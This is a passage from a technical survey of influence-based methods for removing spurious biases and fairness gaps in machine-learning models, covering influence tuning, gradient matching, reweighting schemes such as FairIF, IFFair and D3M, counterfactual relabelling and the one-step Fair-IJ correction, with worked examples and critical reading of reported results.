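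The two attributes agree in 99.7% of the 5,000 training sentences, leaving only 15 bias-conflicting examples. A model that looked only at the order of "the" and "a" would get 66.7% of the test set right. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 75.33%, not far above that. Influence tuning did better than embedding tuning, but by less than one point. Han and Tsvetkov suggest that this is because grammatical knowledge is spread over many layers, whereas embedding tuning measures influence only in the last.

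Results on this task varied widely between runs. Adversarial training beat ordinary fine-tuning by 8 points on average, but with a p-value of 0.179 this could easily be chance. Influence tuning beat adversarial training by 5 points, which is only suggestive without a direct test.

Adversarial training may struggle on MSGS because, when the spurious attribute and the label nearly always agree, a network that hides the attribute must also hide most of the information about the label. Influence tuning compares examples only within a class, so it doesn't create this conflict directly.

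The MSGS gains may not carry over to models with more pretraining than BERT, which may have less of this bias to correct. Warstadt and colleagues found that models learn to represent grammatical features after little pretraining but need far more before they prefer them. RoBERTa-base, pretrained on about 30 billion words compared with about 3.3 billion tokens for BERT, needed few or no bias-conflicting examples to choose the grammatical rule.

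### Fewer labels for the spurious attribute

Influence tuning requires labels for the spurious attribute. Labeling is trivial in the marker task, but to correct a toxicity detector, people would need to annotate the comments. Han and Tsvetkov therefore tested how accuracy changes when only part of the training set has attribute labels.

| Share with attribute labels | Sentence length: influence tuning | Sentence length: embedding tuning | MSGS: influence tuning | MSGS: embedding tuning |
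|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78.24% | 78.84% | 81.74% | 84.90% |
| 10% | 78.68% | 80.80% | 80.48% | 81.56% |
| 20% | 80.65% | 80.44% | 83.90% | 81.56% |
| 50% | 80.13% | 81.07% | 93.57% | 82.80% |
| 100% | 80.48% | 82.20% | 88.23% | 87.45% |

Han and Tsvetkov conclude that both methods still outperform the baselines with labels for only 5% to 20% of the examples. On sentence length this is nearly true, since influence tuning with 5% labeled falls just short of adversarial training. On MSGS, five of the eight results with limited labels are below adversarial training's 83.41%. But adversarial training used attribute labels for the whole training set, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the new methods.

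Some of these runs failed to learn even the training data and ended at 50% accuracy, the level of random guessing. Han and Tsvetkov left them out of the averages, which cover at least three successful runs out of five. They point out that a developer could spot such a failure from training accuracy alone and start again. The exclusion is defensible for that reason, but it hides how unreliable the method became. If two of five runs had also stayed at 50% on the test set, counting them would lower an average of 81.74% to about 69%, below ordinary fine-tuning.

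The MSGS results also rise and fall without a clear pattern. Influence tuning scored 5 points higher with half of the labels than with all of them. More labels should not hurt, so the difference most likely comes from variation between runs. This variation is as large as the method's lead over adversarial training.

The results with the fewest labels are especially hard to interpret. Groups A and B can differ only if the labelled sentences include a bias-conflicting one, and MSGS has only 15 of these. A random 5% of the training set contains fewer than one on average, and 46% of draws contain none. In those draws, influence tuning has no pairs to compare and cannot correct anything. Accuracies of 81.74% and 84.90% are therefore weak evidence that influence tuning works with so few labels.

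### Equal influence and unbiased predictions

To check whether the method worked as designed, Han and Tsvetkov measured the confound influence difference, which is the average score of group A minus that of group B, computed for 40 probing examples with all the training examples in each group. On the sentence-length task, the final difference was 0.093 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.035 after influence tuning. It was 0.019 in a control model trained without markers, so a small difference can appear even when a model never saw the spurious attribute.

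The gap started very high in both fine-tuned models. Each tuning round brought it close to zero, but it rose again during the ordinary steps that followed. Relying on the marker still lowers the ordinary loss, and nothing counteracts this until the next round. The gap still ended lower than under ordinary fine-tuning. The pattern on MSGS was similar, although that task had no control model.

A small gap doesn't guarantee an unbiased model. A classifier might use a sentence embedding with two coordinates, where the first is +1 for long sentences and −1 for short ones, and the second is +1 for one marker and −1 for the other. It adds the first coordinate to twice the second and answers "long" if the total is positive, so the marker always determines its answer. Two long sentences have an embedding cosine of 1 if their markers match and 0 if they don't, so the gap is 1.

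Multiplying the length coordinate by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 leaves every prediction the same, but it raises the cosine for sentences with different markers to 99/101, or about 0.98, and shrinks the gap to 0.02. With the two weights and the two coordinate scales as parameters, the same change reduces the full gradient cosine's gap from 1.43 to 0.10. Both gaps shrink even though the model is as biased as before.

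A large network can also satisfy both losses by memorising the training sentences and giving every sentence of a class the same embedding. The embedding version of the influence loss is then zero and the ordinary loss can be close to zero, but the network may still use the marker to classify new sentences.

These examples show what can happen, but they don't establish whether it happened in BERT. The gain in test accuracy is evidence that influence tuning removed some of the actual bias. But tuning closed 78% of the difference in influence gap between the ordinary model and the control, and only 50% of the difference in accuracy. This is consistent with a correction that changes the gradients more than the predictions, although the two scales need not be proportional. A more direct test would be to swap the marker on each test sentence and count how many predictions change.

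Gradient-based analyses can be deliberately misled. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) merged language models with a second model that dominated the gradients without affecting the predictions. Standard analyses then marked irrelevant words as highly important. Influence tuning isn't intended to mislead, but it does optimise gradients directly. Because the influence gap is its training target, a low gap after tuning is not independent evidence that the bias has gone.

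The opposite error, removing useful knowledge along with the bias, is also possible. In real data, texts that share a spurious attribute often share a subject too. For example, training on one comment that mentions a religion may legitimately help a model classify another that mentions the same religion. Forcing their influence on each other to match that of unrelated comments could remove this useful knowledge.

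Omitting the inverse Hessian is less of a problem for influence tuning than for deleting data, because influence tuning needs only a local signal of whether a small step on one example would currently help another. Gradient cosine doesn't estimate the effect of retraining, but such estimates are fragile in deep networks anyway. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, found that influence fades over the course of training in models including BERT. Yang et al. (2026), in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, defend the omission more generally and extend it to measures of fairness and robustness.

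### Penalising influence on individual features

Influence tuning seems to have no published replication, and later work has hardly used it. Several related methods exist, and researchers have tested some of them more widely.

*Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021) proposes rewarding a network during training for having similar gradients on two images that people consider similar. Han and Tsvetkov cite it as a precedent, although its observed benefit was faster training rather than removing a bias.

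Another line of work penalises models for relying on particular input features. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) used input gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a feature, such as a pixel, changes. An annotator marks the features that should not matter, and training penalises large input gradients on them.

In *Right for Better Reasons*, Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021) multiplied this gradient by an influence term, which measures how much changing a feature in a training example would change the model's parameters. The exact term contains the inverse Hessian, which they replaced with the identity matrix, much as gradient cosine does. Their penalty needs a mask over an image's features instead of a group label. A mask works well for a caption in the corner of a photograph but cannot mark an attribute such as sentence length, which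 isn't located in any one word.

Shao and colleagues tested the method on a classifier for horses and dogs that relied on source tags printed on the photographs. They replaced either the tagged regions or everything else with random content. An unbiased model should do well when the tagged regions are replaced and badly when everything else is.

| Training | Accuracy with the marked regions randomised | Accuracy with everything else randomised |
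|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71% | 74% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 81% | 65% |
| Influence penalty | 84% | 76% |

The influence penalty gave the best result in the first column, but its value in the second column, which should have fallen, rose slightly. By that second measure, the simpler input-gradient penalty corrected the model better. On images of diseased leaves, the influence penalty did better on both measures, raising accuracy from 50% to 62% with the background randomised and lowering it from 70% to 51% with the leaf randomised.

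*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022), a later comparison that shares three authors with *Right for Better Reasons*, found the influence penalty competitive on digits with a planted spurious attribute, where it reached 99.1% accuracy. On one of two test sets from ISIC19, a dataset of skin lesion images, it reached 80.3% ± 5.6, while the five other methods scored between 87.5% and 88.4% with far less variation. Influence penalties can therefore be less stable than simpler penalties that use the same annotations.

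### Aligning gradients across domains

A closer relative of influence tuning comes from domain generalisation, which tries to make models work on data from new sources. A domain is a part of the data with a common origin, such as one hospital or one country. Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, reward a model when the average gradients of different domains point in similar directions. With two domains and average gradients G₁ and G₂, the loss is

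L − γ G₁ᵀG₂

where L is the ordinary loss and γ sets the strength of the reward. If the inner product is positive, a small step that helps one domain also helps the other. In a linear example with a reliable feature and several spurious ones, ordinary training reached 97% accuracy on the training domains and 57% on a new domain. Gradient matching reached 93% on both.

Like the influence loss, this inner product has a gradient that needs second derivatives. Shi and colleagues avoid them with an algorithm called Fish. It copies the parameters, takes a small step of size α on a batch from the first domain and then another on a batch from the second. By the second step the parameters have moved, so the second gradient is approximately G₂ − αH₂G₁, where H₂ is the Hessian of the second domain. Averaged over both orders of the domains, the total move is

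−α (G₁ + G₂) + (α²/2) ∇(G₁ᵀG₂)

The last term increases the inner product without the need to calculate a second derivative. Fish then moves the original parameters part of the way towards the copy. On one image task, it ran about ten times faster than direct optimisation of the matching loss. Han and Tsvetkov did not try a comparable shortcut, which would need a different form for influence tuning because the influence loss reduces a squared difference between cosines.

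The comparison most relevant to learned biases in text used CivilComments, which has about 269,000 training comments. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and measured its accuracy on the demographic group where it was least accurate. Fish reached 72.8%, compared with 56% to 58% for ordinary training and 66.2% for plain reweighting. Distributionally robust optimisation, which trains on the group with the highest current loss, reached 69.1%.

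Distributionally robust optimisation uses the same kind of group labels as influence tuning and needs no second derivatives. Han and Tsvetkov mention it but did not compare it with their method, so it is unclear whether influence tuning justifies the extra computation. Influence tuning may have an advantage once a network has memorised its bias-conflicting examples. Their loss is then small, so a method driven by loss gets little signal from them. Gradient cosine does not depend on the size of a gradient, so these examples still count in full.

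*Combating Unknown Bias with Effective Bias-Conflicting Scoring and Gradient Alignment* (2021) describes the same memorisation problem. Its remedy is also called gradient alignment, but it adjusts the size of the gradients. At each step, it scales down the total contribution of the examples that fit the bias to match that of the bias-conflicting examples.

Gradient matching depends on informative groups. When Shi and colleagues replaced the domains with random groups, accuracy on an artificial task with coloured shapes fell from 100% to 50%. Ordinary training gave the same 50%, so matching gradients across random groups did nothing to correct the reliance on colour in this task.

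Fish was also less successful on a second collection of seven image datasets, averaging 67.1% accuracy against 67.0% for ordinary training. On the coloured-digit dataset, a standard test for spurious attributes, Fish reached 51.6% and ordinary training reached 52.0%. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that the angles between the Fish update and each domain's gradient fluctuate considerably during training, so Fish's shortcut may fail to keep the gradients aligned in practice.

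Other methods in this family compare different properties of the gradients. *Fishr* (2021) matches the variance of the gradients within each domain, and its experiments favour ignoring the gradients of the layers that extract features, as embedding tuning also does. AND-mask sets a component of the gradient to zero when its sign differs between domains. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) gives a theoretical reason for all of these methods by proving that a model whose predictions depend on the right causes in every domain has matching gradients. It does not prove the converse, so matching the gradients encourages such a model but does not guarantee it.

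For language tasks, *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) takes an approach close to embedding tuning but without labels for the spurious attribute. The method trains a separate model that captures only the bias and uses it to find pairs of sentences with similar representations in that model but different labels. The main model then learns to keep the two embeddings in each pair apart. Embedding tuning instead makes the embeddings of sentences with the same label but different spurious attributes more alike.

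## Reweighting and removing examples to close gaps between groups

Reweighting changes how much each training example counts in the ordinary training loss, and removing an example sets its weight to zero. Developers compute how each training example influences a gap between the groups, choose new weights that should shrink the gap, and retrain. They often need group labels only for a validation set, a smaller set of examples held back from training, whereas influence tuning changes the loss itself and needs labels for the spurious attribute in the training data.

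### Measuring a gap

Suppose a bank's model predicts who will repay a loan, and a positive prediction means approval. Demographic parity requires the model to approve the same share of each group:

P(ŷ = 1 | a = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | a = 1)

where ŷ is the prediction and *a* is the group. This measure ignores who actually repays. If 60% of one group and 30% of the other would repay, a perfect classifier has a demographic parity gap of 30 percentage points and can close it only by making mistakes.

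Other measures use the true label. Among people who would repay, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share the model approves. Among people who would not repay, the true negative rate (TNR) is the share it rejects. Equal opportunity requires the same TPR in both groups, and equalised odds also requires the same TNR. The accuracy gap is the difference in overall accuracy between the groups.

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The groups are usually combinations of label and attribute, such as old women and young women for a model that predicts age from a photograph. Making predictions worse for the better-served group can close a gap, but it can't raise worst-group accuracy.

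All of these measures count predictions, so influence scores need a smooth target function in their place. For equal opportunity, Li and Liu (2022), in *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence*, use the difference in average loss on the positive examples of each group:

f(θ) = | average loss (a = 1, y = 1) − average loss (a = 0, y = 1) |

The loss gap can differ from the TPR gap it replaces. If the model gives every positive example a probability of 0.6 in one group and 0.95 in the other, it approves all of them, so the TPR gap is zero, but the loss gap is 0.46.

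### FairIF

Wang, Wu and He (2022), in *FairIF*, first train a model to convergence in the ordinary way. They then measure its TPR gap D and TNR gap E on a validation set with group labels, using a technique called Gumbel-softmax to make both rates differentiable. With sᵢ and tᵢ as the influence scores of training example i on the two gaps, they look for the weight changes εᵢ that minimise

(D + Σᵢ sᵢεᵢ)² + (E + Σᵢ tᵢεᵢ)² + λ‖ε‖

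Because the scores are additive, each bracket is the first-order prediction of the gap that will remain. The last term penalises large weight changes, for which the prediction is less reliable. They then retrain the model with weights of 1/n + εᵢ instead of 1/n.

In the four-point example, the probing examples (1, 1) for group A and (1, 3) for group B had a loss gap of 0.8. The scores on this gap are 0.48 for each copy of (1, 1), 1.92 for (2, 2) and −2.88 for (2, 5). The smallest weight changes that should close the gap are to lower (2, 2) from 0.25 to 0.13 and each (1, 1) to 0.22, and to raise (2, 5) to 0.44. Retraining with these weights gives θ = 1.97 and a gap of 0.06. The loss for group B falls from 0.98 to 0.53, but the loss for group A rises from 0.18 to 0.47.

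Wang and colleagues equalise both the true positive rate (TPR) and the true negative rate (TNR) because they also want to close the accuracy gap, but equal rates don't guarantee equal accuracy. If both groups have a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%, but 60% of one group and 30% of the other are positive, their accuracies differ by 6 percentage points. Their proof covers only cases where the groups have the same share of positive examples or where both classes are about equally hard to predict.

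FairIF was tested on two sets of face photographs with the image classifier ResNet-18. The CelebA model predicts whether someone has blond hair, and the groups are men and women. The FairFace model predicts gender, and the groups are Black and white people. The table also shows results from using only part of the validation set. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Training | CelebA: accuracy | CelebA: accuracy gap | CelebA: TPR gap | FairFace: accuracy | FairFace: accuracy gap | FairFace: TPR gap |
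|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.41% | 4.54 | 49.75 | 86.68% | 7.23 | 6.10 |
| FairIF, full validation set | 95.37% | 3.81 | 31.45 | 86.63% | 4.14 | 1.05 |
| FairIF, 50% of it | 95.59% | 4.14 | 39.81 | 86.17% | 5.01 | 1.52 |
| FairIF, 25% | 95.31% | 4.85 | 37.48 | 86.91% | 5.63 | 1.32 |
| FairIF, 10% | 93.17% | 5.19 | 47.53 | 85.49% | 6.44 | 2.98 |

With the full validation set, FairIF narrowed these gaps with almost no loss of accuracy. On CelebA, its TPR gap was smaller than those of the four other methods compared, which ranged from 34.75 to 41.08 points. FairIF gave more weight to blond men, who are rare in the data, and less to blond women. This resembles ordinary group balancing, except that the weights vary within each group and the training data needs no group labels.

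Wang and colleagues also report the average of the TPR and TNR gaps, but their averages for the image datasets can't be right. On CelebA, they report an average of 12.2 points after reweighting, although half of the TPR gap alone is 15.7 points.

FairIF helps less when the validation set is smaller. With a tenth of the original validation set, it lost more than two points of accuracy on CelebA, barely changed the TPR gap and made the accuracy gap worse than under ordinary training. A likely reason is the small number of blond men. Wang and colleagues count 1,749 in CelebA, and their validation sets are five to ten times smaller than the training sets, so a tenth of the validation set contains perhaps 15 to 35. A TPR of around 50% measured on 25 people has a standard error of 10 points, so part of the gap that the weights correct is only noise.

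Wang and colleagues address this risk by bounding how far the TPR gap on new data can exceed the gap on the validation set. One term of the bound is 3√(ln(2/δ)/2m), where *m* is the number of validation examples and δ is the probability that the bound fails. For 1,000 examples and δ = 5%, this term alone is 13 points, about twice FairFace's original TPR gap. The bound shows that more validation data helps, but the measured results are a better guide to how much is enough.

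### Fairness under a utility constraint

Li and Liu choose weights that should close the gap without making the model worse at its task. Let wᵢ be the share of its weight that training example i loses, so that wᵢ = 1 means removal. Let Fᵢ and Uᵢ be the estimated changes in the fairness gap and in the total validation loss if example i is removed. With *f* as the current gap, they solve

minimise Σ wᵢ, subject to Σ wᵢFᵢ = −f, Σ wᵢUᵢ ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1

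This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. The first constraint closes the estimated gap, and the second keeps the estimated loss from rising. Minimising the total reduction keeps as much of the training data as possible.

They only lower weights, because they suspect that much unfairness comes from prejudiced labels. Some unqualified members of the favoured group may have received positive labels, and some qualified members of the other group may have received negative ones. Lowering the weight of such examples could make a model fairer and more accurate.

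Li and Liu prove that, to first order, lowering the weights of some training examples can narrow the gap without raising the validation loss. The proof requires that the gradients of the gap and the loss point in different directions and that the training gradients span all the parameters. Lowering weights is enough because the training gradients sum to zero at the minimum, so raising one example's weight has the same first-order effect as lowering the weights of all the others. The theorem guarantees only some narrowing, so the gap may not close.

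In the four-point example, removing (2, 2) reduces the gap by an estimated 0.48, and removing each copy of (1, 1) reduces it by an estimated 0.12. The total of 0.72 is less than the required 0.8, so the program has no solution. In such cases, Li and Liu use a second program that minimises the estimated gap while capping the total weight removed. Without a tight cap, this program would remove all three points, leaving a predicted gap of 0.08. But retraining on the remaining point, (2, 5), gives θ = 2.5, which reverses the gap to 1.0 in favour of group B and raises the total loss from 1.16 to 1.25. With a cap of one example, the program removes only (2, 2). The predicted gap is then 0.32, but retraining closes it completely.

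Losing one of four points is an extreme change, but Li and Liu expect the same kind of error in real data, because the influence estimate becomes less precise as more weight changes and because the smooth target differs from the real measure. They add two settings that tighten or relax the constraints, then try several values and check each on the validation set. The influence scores determine which examples lose weight first, and retraining shows how much weight to remove.

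Wang and colleagues included this method in their own tests of logistic regression on three tabular datasets. Adult covers income, German covers credit risk, and COMPAS covers reoffending. The groups are men and women in Adult and German, and Black and white defendants in COMPAS.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Accuracy gap | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Ordinary training | 69.76% | 17.40 | 30.3 |
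| Adult | Li and Liu | 68.79% | 15.85 | 26.8 |
| Adult | FairIF | 68.97% | 15.34 | 26.5 |
| German | Ordinary training | 75.50% | 15.45 | 4.1 |
| German | Li and Liu | 72.01% | 13.25 | 10.7 |
| German | FairIF | 74.68% | 8.68 | 2.4 |
| COMPAS | Ordinary training | 68.09% | 2.09 | 22.0 |
| COMPAS | Li and Liu | 67.32% | 1.01 | 16.3 |
| COMPAS | FairIF | 67.53% | 0.28 | 21.8 |

In these tests, Li and Liu's method did reduce accuracy, by up to 3.5 points on German. It also narrowed the accuracy gap on that dataset but more than doubled the TPR gap. On COMPAS, FairIF almost closed the accuracy gap but hardly changed the TPR gap.

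A second comparison supports Li and Liu's claim more strongly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IFFair*, tested a baseline called CostFree, which matches Li and Liu's method, and obtained valid results on four of seven datasets. Accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points when CostFree targeted the false positive rate (the share of negative examples that the model wrongly approves), and by up to 2.5 points when it targeted demographic parity. Li and Liu predict such a difference, since they claim fairness without loss of accuracy only for equal opportunity and accept that demographic parity conflicts with accuracy when the groups' true rates differ.

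The two sets of results are hard to combine. Ordinary logistic regression reached 82.6% on Adult in Yang and colleagues' tests but only 69.8% in Wang and colleagues', so at least one of the set-ups is unusual.

### IFFair and the difference in influence between groups

Instead of starting from a fairness measure, IFFair compares an example's influence on the two groups. For a training example z, it computes

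Iₐ(z) = Σ score(z, z′), summed over all z′ in group a

where score(z, z′) is the influence score of z on the example z′. If group 0 is the disadvantaged group, a negative value of I₀(z) − I₁(z) means that removing z should help that group more than the other.

One variant, IFFair-Uniform, gives the same reduced weight to every example that harms group 0 and helps group 1. It searches for the weight that most reduces a combined fairness score without lowering utility by more than a set fraction. The other variant, IFFair-Diverse, uses a linear program much like Li and Liu's to give each harmful example its own weight.

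As Yang and colleagues describe the algorithm, both sums in the difference in influence run over the training data. The gradients of all training examples sum to zero at the minimum, so the two groups' total gradients are equal and opposite, and I₁(z) = −I₀(z) for every example. The difference is therefore twice the influence on the disadvantaged group, so it adds no information and both variants select the same examples. A utility constraint based on total training loss would also have no effect, because every example's estimated influence on that total is zero. With regularisation or incomplete training, the gradients don't cancel exactly. Li and Liu avoid the problem by measuring influence on separate validation data.

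IFFair-Diverse reduced the gaps between groups in logistic regression models by 54% to 82% on average, depending on the measure. The measures were demographic parity, the false positive rate (which Yang and colleagues call equality of opportunity), equalised odds and the error rate. Accuracy rose on four of the seven datasets, stayed the same on one and fell on two.

However, accuracy alone overstates the improvement. On LSAC, a dataset of law students, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 77.8%, but AUC, which measures how well the model ranks positive examples above negative ones, fell from 0.866 to 0.825. The gain in accuracy therefore probably came from moving predictions across the threshold. AUC also fell on at least four other datasets.

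Yang and colleagues checked whether improving one fairness measure had worsened another. None of the four gaps widened on any of the seven datasets. This is a useful counterexample to the conflict seen on the German dataset, although the measures overlap and the results have no error bars.

The experiments also included a small neural network, with influence computed only for its last layer. On the Adult dataset, IFFair's individual weights reduced the gap in false positive rates from 11.3 to 6.7 points and left accuracy almost unchanged. A much simpler method, which weights examples by how rare their combination of group and label is, reduced the gap to 0.4 points but lowered accuracy by 4 points.

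### Removing the examples that harm the worst group

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, aim to raise worst-group accuracy by removing examples. They use TRAK to estimate how much each training example i contributes to the model's confidence in the correct label of each validation example. Averaging these scores within a group *g* gives τ(g)ᵢ, and a group alignment score combines the groups:

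Aᵢ = Σ_g exp(βℓ_g) τ(g)ᵢ / Σ_g exp(βℓ_g)

Here ℓ_g is the model's average loss on group *g*, so groups with a higher loss count more. β is set to 1. If β were zero, all groups would count equally. If it were very large, only the group with the highest loss would count, which could neglect another group with a high loss.

Suppose two groups have losses of 1.2 and 0.2, so their weights in the score are 73% and 27%. A training example that contributes −0.3 to the first group and +0.5 to the second has a score of about −0.08. D3M removes this example, but would keep it if the score were a plain average, which is +0.1.

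D3M removes every example with a negative score and retrains. Jain and colleagues found that this rule removes only slightly more examples than the number that works best on the validation set. On the CelebA age task, D3M outperformed balancing the groups while removing 2.4 times fewer examples. Balancing can require discarding much of the data when one group is small.

The table compares worst-group accuracy on four tasks. Waterbirds contains images of birds placed on land or water backgrounds, and MultiNLI is a natural language inference dataset.

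| Method | Group labels needed | CelebA age | CelebA hair | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% | 67.2% |
| Auto-D3M | None | 76.0% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| D3M | Validation | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| Equalising groups by removal | Training and validation | 68.5% | 88.3% | 85.5% | 67.8% |
| Equalising groups by weight | Training and validation | 75.6% | 88.4% | 81.2% | 68.4% |
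| Distributionally robust optimisation | Training and validation | 74.8% | 90.6% | 72.5% | 77.7% |

D3M matched or beat both ways of equalising the groups on every task, although it had no group labels for the training data. Its advantage over equal group weights ranged from zero on the age task to 7.6 points on MultiNLI. These results are stronger evidence for influence-based selection than a comparison with ordinary training would be, because simple balancing already closes much of the gap.

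Jain and colleagues averaged TRAK scores over 100 models, each trained on half of the data. Averaging should make the scores depend less on any single run, but for a modest dataset, training these models may cost more than labelling the groups.

Auto-D3M finds the groups itself. Within each class, it lists the training examples' influence scores on each validation example. It then finds the direction in which these lists vary most (the top principal component) and splits the validation examples by their position along it. The idea is that if a model relies on a spurious attribute, its predictions will depend on different training examples for the two groups. D3M then uses this split in place of group labels.

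Jain and colleagues point out that no method can close the gap for every possible group, because any imperfect classifier has zero accuracy on the group made up of its own mistakes. Auto-D3M works only if the neglected group depends on distinct training data. Its threshold also always assigns 35% of a class's validation examples to the worse-performing side, whatever the group's actual size. On the hair task, where blond men are far rarer than that, it scored 6 points below D3M. The direction of greatest variation might also reflect a harmless difference, so someone should look at the examples on each side before removing anything.

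### Changing examples instead of their weights

Lowering the weight of an example with a wrong label discards whatever else it could teach the model. Yao and Liu (2023), in *On the Cause of Unfairness*, estimate how a fairness gap would change if an example had a different label, different features or a different group. If ẑ is the altered version of z, the estimated reduction in the gap *f* is proportional to

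−∇f(θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ [∇L(z, θ₀) − ∇L(ẑ, θ₀)]

This is the relabelling formula with a fairness gap as the target. Removal is the special case with no replacement example ẑ. The method computes these values for all training examples, replaces the examples that have the highest values, and retrains the model.

Changing an example's group is harder than changing its label, because the model often does not use the group as an input. To have any effect, the change must alter other features, such as an applicant's income or job. Yao and Liu train a generative network to turn the features of one group into realistic features of the other while changing them as little as possible. They then label the new example with the original model's prediction. They use the same method for other features, such as whether a face looks young or old.

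This last step is a weakness when the original model is biased, because the altered examples inherit that bias. Yao and Liu stress that their altered examples are practical approximations and lack the guarantees of causal inference.

They tested the method on COMPAS, Adult, CelebA and 1,000 synthetic examples, retraining ten times for each setting. Changing labels was highly effective on the three real datasets but not on the synthetic one, whose labels were correct by construction. It became more effective on the synthetic data when they added wrong labels, which suggests that wrong labels caused part of the unfairness in the real data. Changing the group helped in most cases, especially with demographic parity. Simply removing examples could do badly on the small synthetic dataset. On COMPAS, the estimated and actual changes in demographic parity were largely linearly related.

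They also created a known imbalance by adding many copies of high-earning men's records to the Adult dataset. The examples their method selected for a change of group were almost all men, and replacing them with generated examples of women made the model fairer. In another test, they flipped labels at different rates for each group, and the method identified the flipped labels with far higher precision than random selection.

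A label is not necessarily wrong just because changing it narrows the gap. If the target is demographic parity, flipping enough correct labels would also narrow it. Li and Liu avoid altering the data because training on falsified records may be legally questionable. Caton and Haas (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, write that reweighting can preserve more accuracy than relabelling, but they warn that it can make a classifier less stable and the process less transparent. Where people can check the selected labels, relabelling can correct an actual error, whereas a lower weight only reduces the error's effect. Yao and Liu offer no general rule for how many examples to change, so developers still have to retrain with different numbers and measure the gap each time.

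## Changing the parameters directly without retraining

The influence formula predicts what the parameters would be if certain training examples had been missing. Reweighting methods use that prediction to choose examples and then retrain. One-step correction skips the retraining and moves the parameters directly to the predicted values. Much of the technique comes from machine unlearning, which aims to remove the effect of particular training data from a trained model.

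### The update for a set of examples

To remove a set S from *n* training examples, the update is

θ_new = θ₀ + (1/n) H⁻¹ Σ ∇L(z, θ₀), summed over all z in S

This is the earlier formula for removing one example, with a sum of gradients in place of a single one. Adding a gradient raises the loss on its example, and 1/n is each example's weight in the training loss. Because the Hessian is the same for every example, developers can add up the gradients first and solve for the whole set at once.

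In the four-point example, removing (2, 5) this way moves θ from 1.6 to 1.24, while retraining gives 1. A Newton step comes closer by using the curvature of the examples that remain. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) describes such a step for a removed set. In the notation used here, it replaces H with H₋S, the Hessian without the examples in S:

θ_new = θ₀ + (1/n) H₋S⁻¹ Σ ∇L(z, θ₀)

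Suppose S contains (2, 5) and (2, 2). Their gradients add up to −1.2, so the ordinary update gives θ = 1.6 − 0.3/2.5 = 1.48. The Hessian without them is 0.5, so the Newton step gives 1.6 − 0.3/0.5 = 1, which matches retraining. The Newton step accounts for the curvature that the two points supplied together, which a sum of separate estimates misses.

*Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) describes the Newton update for a convex loss with regularisation. It cites earlier work in which the update was much faster than retraining and gave comparable performance. Deep networks don't meet the convexity condition.

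Two of the main papers on one-step debiasing omit the factor 1/n from their printed update formulas, although they define the Hessian as an average over examples. Using such a formula to replace (2, 5) with (2, 2) in the four-point model would move θ to −0.8 instead of 1. In practice, developers often tune the step length and use the formula mainly to find the direction.

### The fair infinitesimal jackknife

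*Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) uses the update to reduce gaps between groups. Its method, Fair-IJ, requires the training data and a validation set with group labels, but the corrected model doesn't require group labels when it is in use.

The target function is a smooth version of the demographic parity or equalised odds gap on the validation set. A training example with a positive score widens the gap. Sattigeri and colleagues prove that dropping every such example gives the lowest first-order estimate of the gap. But this estimate can fall below zero, which means that the advantage has switched to the other group and a new gap may be opening. The linear approximation also becomes less accurate as more examples are dropped.

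Fair-IJ therefore drops only the *k* most harmful examples. It applies the update for the top example and measures the gap on the validation set, then does the same for the top two, the top three and so on. It stops when the gap no longer falls.

In the four-point example, the loss gap between (1, 1) and (1, 3) starts at 0.8. Dropping (2, 2) with the formula reduces the gap to 0.32, and then dropping the two copies of (1, 1) reduces it to 0.20 and 0.08. Retraining on the one remaining point would instead reverse the gap and widen it to 1.0. The edited model is fairer because the formula underestimates the effect of removal. A one-step correction can thus reduce a bias even when it predicts retraining badly, as long as someone measures the result. But the edited model then differs from the one that training without those examples would have produced.

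Sattigeri and colleagues avoid storing a large matrix by using a recurrence that estimates the inverse Hessian from gradients, one example at a time. They also use the validation set to choose a scaling factor, which can compensate for the missing 1/n. However, the recurrence as printed changes its starting vector only in the direction of the first training example's gradient. If the experiments used exactly this formula, Fair-IJ barely accounted for curvature, and its success would come mainly from gradient products and tuning.

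Fair-IJ was tested on a network with one hidden layer, using the Adult income data and Coverage, which records whether Black and white Californians have public health insurance. An edit based on the 500 most influential examples reduced the demographic parity gap on test data from 0.18 to 0.01 on Adult and from 0.22 to 0.01 on Coverage. Over ten runs, Fair-IJ consistently reached smaller gaps than two methods that add a fairness penalty to training and two that adjust a finished model's predictions. Applying those methods to the edited model often gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness than applying them to the original.

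A third test used comments labelled as toxic or harmless, with comments that mention Muslims as the disadvantaged group. BERT stayed frozen, and training and editing changed only a small added part, either a classifier on top or ten "trigger tokens" (adjustable vectors at the input). Each target has its own edit, so the table gives a separate balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) for each gap.

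| Added part | Method | Equalised odds gap | Balanced accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Ordinary training | 0.314 | 57.3% | 0.246 | 58.4% |
| Linear classifier | Fairness penalty | 0.133 | 57.9% | 0.185 | 57.5% |
| Linear classifier | Fair-IJ | 0.125 | 58.6% | 0.011 | 57.1% |
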